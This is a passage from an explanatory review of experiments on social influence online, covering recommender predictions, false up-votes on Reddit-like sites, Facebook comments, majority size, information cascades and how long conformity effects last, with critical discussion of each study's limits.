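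*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no such pull from people's own earlier scores. Reviewers scored a research paper, then saw an improved version and could revise their scores, while a control group saw only the improved version. If the reviewers had stuck too closely to their first scores, the control group would have scored the paper higher. For the overall score, the probability that a randomly chosen control score exceeded a randomly chosen revised one was 0.505, where 0.5 means no difference. The trial does not contradict the television results, because the reviewers had a concrete reason to change their minds and people rating a sitcom had none. It is evidence against the idea that any number a person has recently used will pull the next one toward it.

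If a displayed rating of 4.5 works only as an anchor, it should have the same effect whether the page presents it as Mira's predicted rating or as the average of all buyers. If she treats it as evidence, which label should carry more weight depends on the product. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) tested when each kind of number is worth following in a large preregistered online experiment. Ratings by other consumers helped people choose well when everyone agreed on which product was better. When tastes differed, those ratings did not help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. For novels and jokes, a sensible person would therefore give more weight to a personal prediction than to the average of all buyers. The experiment measured how much people gained from their choices, not how far their opinions moved, so it does not show which number shifts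 opinions more.

Anchoring also complicates the experiments in which students rated faces and then saw a group's supposed rating. A group rating of 6 is evidence of what other people think, but the number itself could also pull a student's later rating toward 6. To isolate conformity, researchers would need a comparison group that saw the same number from a non-social source. This objection applies less to the picture experiment by Zhu and colleagues, because participants answered by picking a picture and could not copy a number from the screen.

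### Informing users or only showing them a film

A recommendation can also change what people choose without changing their opinions, by making them aware of an item. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, separated this effect from changes in opinion using an experiment on MovieLens that ran from March to October 2021.

For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. Chance then sent one film from each group into each of three sets:

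- The researchers left the control films alone.
- The exposure-only films could appear in a survey that showed users a poster and a title, and asked how they expected to rate the film and how sure they were.
- The recommended films could appear in the same survey and also among the eight "top picks" at the top of the home page, where users could see the predicted rating and click for details.

The survey itself never displayed a predicted rating. Of 4,572 users whom the researchers invited, 1,006 stayed in long enough for the main analysis.

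Recommending films increased viewing more than exposure alone did. Among groups in which at least one film had appeared in the survey or the top picks, users watched about 1.2% of the control films. Under the stricter of two measures, which was meant to exclude films people had seen before the experiment, exposure raised this to 1.4% and recommendation to 3.2%. Under the looser measure, which counted any new rating, the figures were 2.3% and 3.6%. The survey probably inflated the looser figure for exposure by prompting people to rate films they had seen long ago.

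Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra effect of recommendation to information. The June 2026 version of their paper keeps that conclusion and adds that the effect is strongest among less experienced users. But unlike a poster in a survey, a top pick sat in the most prominent place on the site, could reappear on later visits, and led to the trailer when clicked. The comparison therefore measures the effects of information and prominence together.

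The survey answers test the informational explanation more directly, and they support it only in part. The 2021 plan, *The Value of Recommender Systems*, predicted that a recommendation would move a user's expected rating toward the platform's prediction and make the user more certain. On average, recommendations did neither. The gap between users' expected ratings and the platform's predictions shrank by 0.015 stars more for recommended films than for comparable ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

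Users who had been unsure about a film did move toward the platform's rating. The regression implies that a recommendation brought the expectations of the most uncertain users about 0.055 stars closer to it. The plan did not single out this group. The result fits the evidence that people with weak preferences are easier to influence, but the shift is much smaller than those in the laboratory.

Part of the difference is surely timing. Laboratory participants rated an item with the prediction on the screen or fresh in their minds, while MovieLens users answered on a later visit, without it. That is close to a test of private opinion, and it suggests that much of the laboratory effect depends on having the number in view. The settings also differed in that MovieLens users were guessing about films they had not seen, had each rated more than 100 films, and had not been shown predictions falsified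 by a point and a half. The comparison also excluded films that people went on to watch, which may have removed some of the users whom the recommendation had persuaded.

Recommendations led users to look for more information about films. Users opened the details page or trailer for 5.7% of the recommended films, compared with 1.2% of comparable films that were not recommended. After they opened a page, their expectations for that film were about 0.19 stars closer to the platform's prediction than expectations for other films. Because users chose which pages to open, curiosity about a film may explain some of this. Still, a recommendation could plausibly change a user's opinion by leading them to read a synopsis or watch a trailer.

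### Whether the displayed number deserves to be followed

If people do treat a prediction as evidence, its accuracy matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared MovieLens users' own expectations with the platform's predictions. Between March 2023 and May 2024, users stated how they expected to rate 26,020 films they said they had not seen, and in 551 of those cases they rated the film at least a day later. Their expectations correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the platform's predictions. Even 0.34 may overstate the predictions' accuracy, since the site displays them and users may have moved some ratings toward them.

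Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap with better models, trained on the same kind of data with each user's latest ratings included. These models reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.59 and ranked a person's films about as well as the users did. On old films with many ratings, they did as well as the users or better.

A user who says they expect to give a film four stars may later give it four stars to be consistent, which would make the expectations look more accurate than they were. Chen and colleagues checked this with films that users had rated years earlier, forgotten and then reported as unseen. Users' new guesses for these films correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced. A more serious limitation is that only about 2% of the expectations were followed by a rating that the researchers could use, and people mostly watch films they expect to like.

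The two sources of information also overlap. When Chen and colleagues combined users' expectations with all the information available to the models, the combination accounted for 51% of the variation in later ratings. The expectations alone would account for roughly 48%, the square of 0.69. Someone with a definite expectation about a film would therefore be right to move a little toward a good prediction, but has little to gain from moving far.

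## Do strangers' votes and comments change opinions on real platforms?

Strangers' votes and comments change what people do on real platforms, at least slightly. One false up-vote raises a comment's later score, and critical comments under a post bring it more clicks. It is much less clear that votes and comments change opinions, because researchers who experiment on live sites can usually record only clicks and votes. One exception is a Facebook experiment accompanied by a survey, in which people who had just read opposing comments moved a little toward the commenters' side.

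### One false vote on a news site

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a site that worked much like Reddit, which the researchers could not name for legal reasons. Users post links to news stories, comment on them and vote comments up or down. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 and covered 101,281 comments. As soon as a user posted a comment, the researchers gave it one false up-vote (4,049 comments), one false down-vote (1,942) or no vote (95,290). They assigned comments to these groups at random because a comment with many early up-votes may just be good and would have done well anyway.

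A false up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up. The effect accumulated as later users saw the raised score, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Researchers call this herding, in which people make similar judgements because they see earlier ones.

The 25% increase is small in absolute terms. Users cast 308,515 votes on the 101,281 comments, or about three per comment, so the average score cannot have been much above three, and a quarter of that is less than one additional vote.

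False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They led some users to vote the comment down too, but led others to vote it up, apparently to correct an unfair score, and over time the two responses cancelled out.

### Changed opinions or more voters

A higher score does not necessarily mean that people had a higher opinion of the comment. Suppose 4 out of every 100 readers would normally vote a comment up and 1 would vote it down, for a score of 3. If a false up-vote only makes the comment more noticeable, and twice as many people vote, the score will be 8 − 2 = 6 although nobody's opinion has changed. The score could also rise because the false vote attracts users who up-vote nearly everything.

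Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* describes how the team separated these explanations. The same users appeared repeatedly in the data, so the researchers could see what kind of voter each one was. Users could also abstain, so the researchers could distinguish a change in how many people voted from a change in how they voted. They found little evidence that the false votes attracted a different type of voter. But within groups of users, the share of up-votes changed, which a change in turnout alone would not cause. Muchnik and colleagues therefore attribute the herding to changed opinion and higher turnout, combined with users' general tendency to vote up.

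That habit may also explain part of the correction of false down-votes. Turnout rose after these too, and because most votes on the site are up-votes, higher turnout tends to raise scores. Some voters may have noticed the comment and voted as they usually do, without trying to correct its score.

Muchnik and colleagues measured opinion change only through votes. They found that similar people voted more favourably on the same kind of comment when someone else had apparently liked it, but they did not ask anyone what they thought of the comment or the issue it discussed. A reader with no strong view may up-vote a comment that already has an up-vote and soon forget it.

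### Topic and friendship

MIT News reports that up-votes produced herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The Stanford economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. That would fit politics, but business doesn't seem more emotional than economics. The 4,049 up-voted comments also averaged fewer than 600 per topic, so some of the topics without herding may have had too few comments to reveal it.

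The result for politics is still notable, since we might expect people to hold firmer views on politics than on most subjects. But users were voting on a stranger's remark, and someone can think a remark slightly better or worse without reconsidering how they will vote in an election.

Herding also depended on whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, took the results to mean that the commenter's friends counteracted the false down-votes. If so, the correction came partly from loyalty and would be weaker on a site where users do not know one another.

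In *The New Personal Influence*, Anspach (2017) gave participants mock Facebook feeds in which either their own friends and family or fictional strangers had endorsed and discussed articles. Endorsements from friends and family influenced what participants chose to read and outweighed their preference for articles that suited their party, while endorsements from strangers had no effect.

Anspach's experiment and the one on the news site measured different things, which may explain why an anonymous vote was enough to influence people on the news site. Anspach measured what people chose to read, and you learn little from a stranger's endorsement about whether an article will interest you. Voters on the news site could already read the comment and only had to decide whether to vote for it.

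### The same test on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger report a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software picked a new post and a new comment every two minutes and gave each a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no vote, sometimes up to an hour later. Four days later it recorded each score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

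| Items | Do votes change an item's position? | Final score after a false up-vote | Final score after a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | No | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | Yes | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | Yes | No clear change | 37% lower |

Ranking may explain why down-votes did lasting damage on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger point out that the earlier site ordered comments only by time, so a false down-vote left a comment where it was, and everyone who scrolled that far could correct it. Reddit ranks items by score, so a comment that loses a point early can drop below others, where fewer people see it and can vote it back up. Another possible reason is that Reddit has few friendships. In Glenski and Weninger's data, more than 99.9% of replies went to someone the user had never replied to before, so most commenters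 had no friends to vote their comments back up.

The results for Reddit comments are less reliable than those for posts. The software was supposed to assign an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote equally often, which should have put about 32,000 comments in each group. But 35,704 comments received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 no vote. Chance would almost never produce such uneven groups, so something probably went wrong when the software assigned the comments or collected the scores. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

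Glenski and Weninger also measured votes, but votes on Reddit determine which items people see, so a changed vote total is weaker evidence of changed opinions there than on the news site. An up-voted post may have collected more votes only because more people saw it.

### Position against social signals

To find out how much of this is due to position, researchers have to vary an item's place on the page and its displayed votes separately. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Ranking Effect* with screenshots of r/popular, a Reddit feed of posts that are getting a lot of attention. They recruited 585 US Reddit users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

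Each participant saw three screenshots of ten real posts. For each screenshot, they had two minutes to select one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts, so the same post appeared first for some people and seventh for others, always between the same neighbours. Half the versions showed the real numbers of up-votes and comments, and the other half hid them. Participants then rated six of the ten posts on how relevant, misleading and well made they seemed.

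Participants were more likely to select posts higher in the feed. They selected the top post in about 36% of the screenshots and a post in the bottom half in about 23%. In a model that accounts for the post's content and the participant's interests, a post in the bottom half had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same post at the top. Each place further down the feed lowered the odds by 6.6%, whether or not participants could see the votes.

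The displayed counts made no detectable difference to which posts people selected. The model's best estimate is that a post with 10,000 more up-votes than another had 3% higher odds of selection, with a range from 6% lower to 13% higher. Neither a post's position nor its displayed counts changed how relevant, misleading or well made people thought it was.

Participants were not aware of the effect of position. Only 27 of the 585 named it as a reason for their choices, while 550 named the content of the post. They were more accurate about up-votes. Only 31 said they had relied on them, and the experiment found no sign that people did.

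This does not establish that people ignore what others like, because every post had already reached the top ten of a feed called "popular". Participants knew that many people had liked each post, even when the researchers hid the numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that votes are a weak way to tell such posts apart. Position on this feed is also partly a social signal, because people who know how r/popular works may take first place to mean that a post is the most popular. The experiment separates position from displayed numbers, but it cannot separate the effect of being first on the screen from the effect of seeming to be the most popular.

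Chan and colleagues measured people's stated wish to click on each post and their quick judgement of it, but not their beliefs about its subject. They found that a ranking can influence what people read without making them think better of it. The ranking could still shape their views indirectly by affecting which arguments they come across.

Earlier experiments also found that position matters more than social signals, but they disagree about whether the signals matter at all. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) showed workers on Mechanical Turk a list of science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. Displayed vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. With the counts shown, people also spent less effort evaluating stories, and the group's recommendations were about as good as without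 them. *Effects of social influence in peer online recommendation*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a herding effect on people's judgements of the stories, but the evidence is again votes.

In *Songs of a Future Past* (2018), Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli tested choices that cost money. They invited 1,107 people, nearly all university students, to listen to ten American hits from 1968 and gave each €1.98, enough to buy two songs. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some received a recommendation from collaborative filtering after their first purchase. None of these signals significantly changed any song's share of the purchases.

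A song's position affected how often people downloaded it. When the researchers placed the songs at random in two rows of five, the song in the first slot received up to 5% more downloads than songs elsewhere. In a scrolling list that showed only three songs at a time, the top two received 45% of all downloads. Those two were an earlier group's favourites and would have been popular in any position, but their lead was much larger than in the other layouts.

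Antenore and colleagues conclude that people rely on others' choices when there are too many options to examine. Participants in their experiment had time to hear every song, and spent about 17 minutes on average doing so. This may explain why social signals had little effect, but the claim that they had "essentially zero effect" goes too far. With groups of this size, a song with a tenth of the purchases would have had to gain or lose six or seven percentage points for the change to be statistically significant. The stars and counts also came from the real choices of an earlier group, so they mostly highlighted songs that people would have bought anyway. In the picture experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the invented majority always opposed the participant's own choice, which is a much stronger test of whether people will switch.

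### Comments under a Facebook post

Unlike a vote count, a comment can show readers that someone objects, and sometimes why. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to test how comments affect the people who see them.

Researchers first advertised posts on racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect real comments. Only about 1% of those users commented, and the commenters were not representative of the audience. In strongly Democratic areas, about 9.5% of users left a supportive reaction such as a like, while 0.8% commented, and more than half of the comments leaned conservative. Someone who judged the audience by its comments would have thought it far more hostile than it was.

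In March and April 2025, Donati and Song showed one of the posts, on environmental justice, to about a million other users. Within each of 18 groups of postcode areas, Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned users to one of four versions of the post. One had no comments, one had two supportive comments, one had two opposing comments, and one had a comment of each kind. Donati and Song used only comments that real users had written, and their software hid new ones so they would not influence later readers. They also kept the numbers of shares and reactions similar across versions.

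The table gives their estimates for every 100,000 people who saw the post.

| Comments | People who expanded the post | Reactions, comments and shares | People who clicked through to the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 20 | 228 |
| Two supportive | 303 | 17 | 231 |
| One of each | 303 | 22 | 240 |
| Two opposing | 302 | 29 | 262 |

Users could see how many comments the post had, but had to expand it to read them. The number alone attracted more people, and did so equally in all three versions with comments. The content of the comments made a difference only after users expanded the post. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and visits to the website by about 15%, while supportive comments had no clear effect on either.

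The 43% increase amounts to only about 24 more interactions among the 265,000 people who saw that version. Nearly all of the additional interactions supported the post. People apparently responded to the critics by defending the organisation, which is the opposite of conformity. Donati and Song suggest that critics may have felt less need to comment when others had already made their point.

The effects were largest in areas where more than 70% of voters had chosen the Republican candidate in 2020. There, opposing comments added about 15 interactions and 45 website visits per 100,000 people. In strongly Democratic areas, the estimates were small and uncertain. Donati and Song know how each area voted but not how each user did, so they cannot tell whether the extra activity in Republican areas came from conservatives.

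This part of the research measured clicks and reactions, which are weak evidence about opinions. Fewer than 0.6% of the people who saw the Facebook post with opposing comments interacted with it in any way, so at most about 1,500 out of 265,000 could have read the comments and changed their opinions because of them.

### What readers believed afterwards

Donati and Song measured opinions in a separate survey of 3,868 American adults on Prolific. Participants saw three of the organisation's posts with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments under each. They could read the comments without clicking. People who saw comments of either kind spent about 40% longer looking at the posts.

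Opposing comments moved participants' attitudes away from the organisation by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 45th. Most of the change was in how favourably people viewed the organisation and how much importance they gave to fair education and environmental justice. Supportive comments had no significant effect.

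The researchers also entered participants in a $100 lottery and asked whether they would give any of their winnings to Color of Change. Among people who saw no comments, 73% said yes. Opposing comments lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the average pledge by $2.60, or about 10%. Neither kind of comment affected how many people signed up for the newsletter.

An organisation that looked only at its clicks would therefore misjudge how opposing comments affect it. The comments bring in about 15% more visitors, but each visitor may be about 7% less likely to donate. The organisation would still gain donors overall, but only if the additional visitors are as generous as the usual ones, which Donati and Song doubt.

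On the news site, positive signals had a lasting effect and negative ones did not, but in this survey only the negative comments had an effect. Donati and Song's explanation is that a supportive comment repeats the post's argument, while an opposing one gives readers something different to consider. Votes on the news site contained no arguments, and users' habit of voting up favoured positive signals. All of Donati and Song's posts were progressive, so every opposing comment was conservative, and they cannot say whether conservative posts would lose support in the same way.

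The survey comes closer to measuring private opinion than any of the experiments with votes. Participants answered in private, and pledging meant giving up a chance of real money, so they had little reason to go along with two strangers for approval. But they answered within minutes of reading the comments, and Donati and Song did not question them again to see whether the influence lasted. In Huang, Kendrick and Yu's face-rating experiment, a group's influence disappeared within a week.

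It is also unclear why the comments worked. Most of the comments, which the researchers had collected from Facebook, gave no reasons, so argument probably played a limited part. Readers may also have taken two comments as a sign of what most people think. Donati and Song tested this by paying participants for accurate guesses about how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement on racial inequality. Democrats who had read opposing comments guessed that progressive views were less common. The shift was smaller and not significant among Republicans, and there was none among independents, yet both Republicans and Democrats became less willing to donate. Opposing comments also made Democrats much angrier than supportive ones did, but Democrats still became less willing to donate.

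## Why do people follow others, and does a bigger majority persuade more?

People follow strangers online at least partly because strangers' choices are evidence about what is good. In most experiments a bigger majority persuades more, but researchers disagree about how the effect grows. People also sometimes move away from a large majority, which would not happen if evidence were their only reason for following others. The wish for approval, another reason to conform, seems to matter less when nobody is watching. In the few experiments that tested people again later, the influence lasted from a few days to six weeks.

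### How much evidence a vote provides

Suppose Mira is 60% sure she picked the better of two novels, and the page then shows her what other buyers chose. If those buyers chose independently, each with a 55% chance of picking the better novel, a single buyer's choice is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is easiest to apply with odds. Mira's 60% confidence in her novel means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A vote for the other novel is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, times as likely if that novel is better than if hers is, so each vote for it divides her odds by 1.22, and each vote for her own novel multiplies them by 1.22. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the lead matters. If the other novel leads by two votes, her odds fall to 1.5/1.22², or about even. If it leads by ten, they fall to 1.5/1.22¹⁰, or 0.2 to 1, and she should be only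 17% sure of her choice.

| Net votes for the other novel | Mira's confidence if all buyers share her taste | Mira's confidence if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 17% | 36% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% |

The last column shows the results if half of the buyers share Mira's taste in novels and the other half's choices are unrelated to her taste. Each vote then has a 52.5% chance of favouring the novel she would prefer, so she needs about twice as many votes to become equally doubtful. If the other half had the opposite taste to hers, the votes would not help her choose.

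A majority is also weaker evidence if buyers copied one another. If the other novel leads by ten votes, but eight of those buyers copied the first two, Mira has only two votes' worth of evidence and should be about 50% sure of her novel instead of 17%.

### Information cascades

Copying can spread until nobody uses their own information, which economists call an information cascade. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019), a review of how people use majority opinion, describes the standard experiment. Participants take turns guessing which of two colours is more common among the balls in an urn. Each participant sees one ball in private and knows everyone's earlier guesses.

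Suppose people take turns drawing a ball in private and guessing which colour is more common, and each sees the earlier guesses. If the first two guess red, the third should guess red even after drawing a blue ball, because two balls outweigh one. The third would guess red either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and should also copy. A run of 150 identical guesses could therefore rest on only two balls. If each ball has a 55% chance of being the more common colour, a cascade of copying like this will settle on the wrong colour about 40% of the time. A majority of 151 people who guessed without seeing one another's guesses would be wrong about 11% of the time.

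Real participants copy less than this model predicts, because they give too much weight to their own ball. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker, in which people followed their private information more often than was good for them. Mercier and Morin point out that this tendency makes long runs more informative, since some people would have broken the run if their own evidence had disagreed. Participants are also more likely to follow a long run than a short one. However, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) mentions experiments in which even professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect actions instead of their own signals.

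People are fairly good at discounting a majority when they know why its members agree. In an experiment by Conway and Schaller that Mercier and Morin describe, participants played an executive choosing between two products. They were less likely to follow their colleagues' unanimous choice if a boss had ordered the colleagues to make it. But people largely ignore statistical signs that opinions aren't independent, such as a record of advisers who nearly always agree. A star average doesn't show how many raters copied earlier ones. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a single false up-vote led to some copying.

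### Does each extra person add as much?

*Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity*, a brain-stimulation study, compared people's behaviour with Bayes' rule. Participants in the comparison group, who received sham stimulation, made a choice and then saw what others had chosen. On average, they believed their first answers were right about 55% of the time, but the true figure was 80%.

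Larger majorities persuaded more. Participants followed a net majority of one in 13.8% of cases and a net majority of three in 56.2%. If the others, like the participant, were right 55% of the time, a net majority of one against the participant would leave the two answers equally likely, so a strict Bayesian would be indifferent. A net majority of three would make the majority's answer 60% likely, so a strict Bayesian would always switch.

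Asch also varied the size of the majority in his line experiments. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that students gave the wrong answer 2.8% of the time when one other person did, 12.8% when two did and 33.3% when three did. Larger groups had no greater effect.

The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a smoother curve in 1981 as part of his social impact theory. In this theory, influence depends on the sources' strength (such as their status), closeness and number. Influence grows with the number of people N as s × Nᵗ, where s is a constant and the exponent t is below 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before. If t were 0.5, four people would have twice the influence of one, and 100 people would have ten times as much. Asch's figures do not fit this curve well, since the second and third people each added more than the first.

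The share of people who agree can matter as well as their number. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose an option. Some followers of Latané expect a newcomer to choose it slightly less than 70% of the time, because minorities have more influence than their size suggests. Theorists of "conformist transmission" expect the newcomer to choose it more than 70% of the time. Mercier and Morin found no decisive evidence favoring either view over a simpler curve, but they found that larger majorities usually persuade more when people answer privately and the question has a correct answer.

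Evidence about products is more mixed. Zhu and colleagues review three experiments from the 1970s that varied how closely other people's evaluations agreed. In two of them, participants judged coffee, and near-unanimous evaluations did not influence them significantly more than varied ones. In the third, students rated a paper plate and conformed more when the earlier ratings were more uniform.

The informational account cannot explain why reversals fell at 20 to 1 in Zhu and colleagues' picture experiment, but that fall may be due to chance. The low overall rate of reversals is a bigger problem. Even the smallest majority, such as 103 against 51, is a lead of 52 votes. If those votes were independent and each 55% likely to be right, someone who began 60% sure of the opposite choice should have ended with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. Nearly everyone should have switched at every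 ratio, but only about a third of choices changed, even after a delay. Participants evidently treated strangers' votes on babies and sofas as very weak evidence, which is reasonable for matters of taste. But even weak evidence should have persuaded more people as the lead grew.

The majority that people see may also differ from the real one. In an experiment from *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 456 Chinese students answered questions such as who bears the main responsibility for the Palestine-Israel conflict, on a scale from 1 to 99. In each of three rounds, they then saw five other participants' answers and revised their own. Software identified about a quarter of each group as a minority. In some groups, it made sure that three of the first five answers shown to a minority member came from that minority.

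Those minority members moved toward the majority more slowly, and majority members moved closer to the minority. When the software instead showed everyone answers similar to their own, the minority held together even more firmly but had less influence on the majority. A recommender system that selects posts can have a similar effect, because users react to the opinions in their feeds and rarely know how common those opinions are.

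### Why a large majority might backfire

Zhu and colleagues' first explanation for the fall at 20 to 1 is that people resist a threat to their freedom, an idea from the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance. This is plausible for a student facing classmates, but it is less obvious why 181 strangers preferring a different sofa would threaten someone's freedom.

The second explanation is that people want to influence the average opinion. Suppose X₁ people support a participant's first choice and X₂ oppose it. The participant's second choice, c, is 0 for sticking with the first choice and 1 for joining the majority. Zhu and colleagues define the participant's influence as the resulting change in the majority's share:

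| X₂ / (X₁ + X₂) − (X₂ + c) / (X₁ + X₂ + 1) |

When 181 people are against and 9 are in favour, one more person who sticks with the minority lowers the majority's share from 95.26% to 94.76%, or 0.50 percentage points. If that person joins the majority instead, the share rises by only about 0.02 points. In general, sticking with the minority changes the share X₂/X₁ times as much as joining the majority, where X₂ is the size of the majority and X₁ the size of the minority. That ratio is about 20 to 1 here and 2 to 1 when 103 people oppose 51.

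But the change is still at most half a percentage point, and sticking with one's choice always has more influence than joining the majority, even when the majority is small. To explain a peak at moderate majorities, Zhu and colleagues would have to assume that conformity pressure grows faster at first and that the wish for influence overtakes it later. Participants would also have had to believe that others would see their choices, which Zhu and colleagues inferred from the recruitment message.

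They did not test either explanation, but suggested measuring how free participants felt and varying whether others could see their choices. Participants may also have found a 181 to 9 split hard to believe for two pictures that seemed about equally good to them.

The idea of moving the average came from Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*. Across 16,454 Amazon books with at least 20 ratings each, the average rating fell by 0.4 stars between the first rating and the twentieth, and later ratings differed more and more from the average that reviewers could see. Wu and Huberman argue that people take the trouble to write a review mainly when it will change the average, so they have little reason to add a five-star review after a hundred others.

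On the film site IMDb, users could rate a film with or without writing a comment. Those who wrote comments rated popular films lower and unpopular films higher than users did overall, which fits the theory that people who disagree are more willing to make an effort. But a book's first reviewers may also be the author's fans, and Wu and Huberman warn that the trend does not show a change of opinion among readers as a whole. Their theory is about who decides to speak, whereas everyone in the picture experiment had to choose.

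A more recent study has the same difficulty. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, analysed more than 6,000 discussions in a Reddit community where people judge one another's behaviour in everyday dilemmas. They compared the verdicts users gave before and after the site revealed the most popular one. Later commenters tended to share the majority's positive or negative view but chose a different verdict. They also gave fewer verdicts and used more persuasive language.

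Goglia and colleagues call this anti-conformity. But they compared groups of comments, so they cannot show that any individual moved away from the majority. Users who agreed with the verdict may just have seen no reason to repeat it. The study adds to the evidence that large majorities discourage people from expressing agreement, but it does not test reactance.

### Approval, anonymity and friends

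If people conform to gain approval, they should conform less when others cannot identify or see them. The experiments that Capuano and Chekroun review mostly support this. In two experiments, with 71 and 205 students, people conformed more face to face than through a computer. In another, 170 students discussed torture in an online chat and conformed more in public answers than in private ones. The majority still influenced their opinions when the researchers asked again after the chat, so public pressure was not the only cause.

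In *Do we advise as one likes?*, people who gave advice adjusted it toward the opinion of the person they were advising. Those who then advised a different person were less likely to keep the adjusted judgement than those who continued with the same person. Some of the agreement was evidently meant to suit the person being advised, rather than a lasting change of opinion.

The social network X provided a much larger test on 12 June 2024, when it stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts, though they can still see who liked their own. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, studied 153,704 posts that 1,045 accounts made in the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. They expected likes to increase for accounts that people might be embarrassed to endorse, such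 as politicians, people on a list of extremists and creators on the subscription site OnlyFans, many of whom sell sexual content. They compared these accounts with those of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

Likes for the risky accounts rose by about 1% relative to the others, with a range from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. Chuai and colleagues conclude that there was no effect, but the range is too wide to rule out a small one. On the same risky accounts, likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, which had remained public, and this change was also not significant. This second estimate is more precise, but the gap between likes and reposts had differed by more than 4% in two of the weeks before the change, so the comparison cannot reliably detect an effect of 1% or 2%.

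Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American users of X to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics. For six controversial topics, such as abortion and gun control, people rated themselves 3 to 5 points more likely if their likes were private. This within-person change was significant for all six topics. Chuai and colleagues play it down because the ranges for public and private likes overlap, but the within-person change is the better test because the same people answered both questions.

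These increases are roughly 8 to 14% of the original scores. An effect that large would have shown up in the platform's data, so people probably overestimated how much privacy would change their behaviour. Another reason for the gap may be that 46.5% of the participants had not heard of the change until the survey, and people who think others can still see their likes have no reason to act differently.

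Friends combine both kinds of influence. In *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*, Lee, Hosanagar and Tan (2015) studied ratings on the film site Flixster. Users' ratings moved toward or away from the crowd's earlier ratings depending on how popular the film was, but always moved toward their friends' ratings. An earlier draft of the paper reported a smaller herding effect for friends than for the crowd, so friends' influence may be more consistent but not stronger. The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings?* (2020) summarises a similar study by Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, in which experienced raters discounted the crowd but kept following their friends.

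Friends may influence users because their choices are better evidence than strangers' choices, as well as because users want their approval. If a friend picks the novel Mira would prefer 70% of the time, the friend's vote for a novel should multiply the odds that she would prefer it by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. That is slightly more than the combined effect of four strangers who agree and are each right 55% of the time. A clearer sign of normative influence is that Flixster users gave higher ratings when more friends could see those ratings, since the size of the audience is not evidence of a film's quality.

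### How long a changed judgement lasts

The students in *Conformity to the opinions of other people* followed a group's ratings of faces for three days but not for seven. In a similar test in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated faces again after 24 hours. They still rated a face higher if other children had supposedly rated it higher, but lower group ratings had no lasting effect.

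Templeton, Stanton and Zaki (2016), in *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, tested whether people can learn a general rule from others' ratings. They showed 120 Stanford students pictures of food and asked them to rate how much they liked each one from 1 to 8. After each answer, some students saw invented peer ratings that favoured healthy foods, and others saw ratings that favoured unhealthy ones. A control group saw no peer ratings.

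Three days later, when no peer ratings were shown, students whose peers had supposedly favoured healthy food rated unhealthy foods 3.95 on average, compared with 4.60 in the control group. The gap was about as large for pictures that had never appeared with a peer rating, so the students may have learned that their peers dislike unhealthy food in general. Peer ratings that favoured unhealthy food had no significant effect on later preferences compared with the control group.

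But Templeton and colleagues did not record the students' preferences before showing them any peer ratings. The gap already appeared in the students' average first ratings, 3.91 against 4.68, and barely changed afterwards. The students may have picked up the rule within the first few pictures, or the groups may have differed from the start. The group that saw healthy ratings also had a lower average body mass index, although the researchers found no link between this and any of their results.

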